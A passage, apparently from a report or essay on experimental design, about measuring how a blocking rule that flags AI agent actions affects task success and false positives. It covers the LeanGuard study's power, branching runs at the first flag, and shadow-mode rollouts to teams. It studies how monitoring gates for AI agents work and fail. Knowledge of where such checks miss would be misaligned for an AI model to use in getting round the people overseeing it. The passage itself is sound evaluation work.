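| Tasks solved | at worst, every run with a flag fails | recoveries after a denial |
| Benefit of tuning | fall in wrong flags | a tuned rule that changes runs differently |

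The first row is a check on the experiment itself, since a rule the agent doesn't know about cannot affect a run before the rule's first flag. Every run record should also state whether the rule was being enforced. Dhuri found the script error by reading the gate's logs 18 days after the runs ended, but checking the enforcement field after the first few runs would have revealed it.

A study that compares whole runs with and without blocking would have to be large. Judging by LeanGuard's reported p-value, an 80% chance of detecting a 1.8-point loss in task success would take about 7,000 pairs of runs, five times as many as LeanGuard had. Most pairs would be uninformative because nothing would be blocked. When LeanGuard repeated the test with one model on 100 tasks, only 65 of the 400 guarded runs contained a block. Branching each run at its first flag, as *BLINDSPOT* does, and continuing each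 branch several times would take less computation. It would also remove the differences that arise before the first flag, which made the largest model's results hard to interpret.

Branched runs can't measure how people respond to a rule, because no one is working under it. To measure that, a company would have to assign teams to shadow mode or enforcement for some months. It would assign whole teams rather than individuals because colleagues share advice and settings. It would count the users who switch the rule off or move work elsewhere, and keep them in their original group for the analysis. Otherwise, a rule that drove away everyone it blocked would appear to have almost no false positives.
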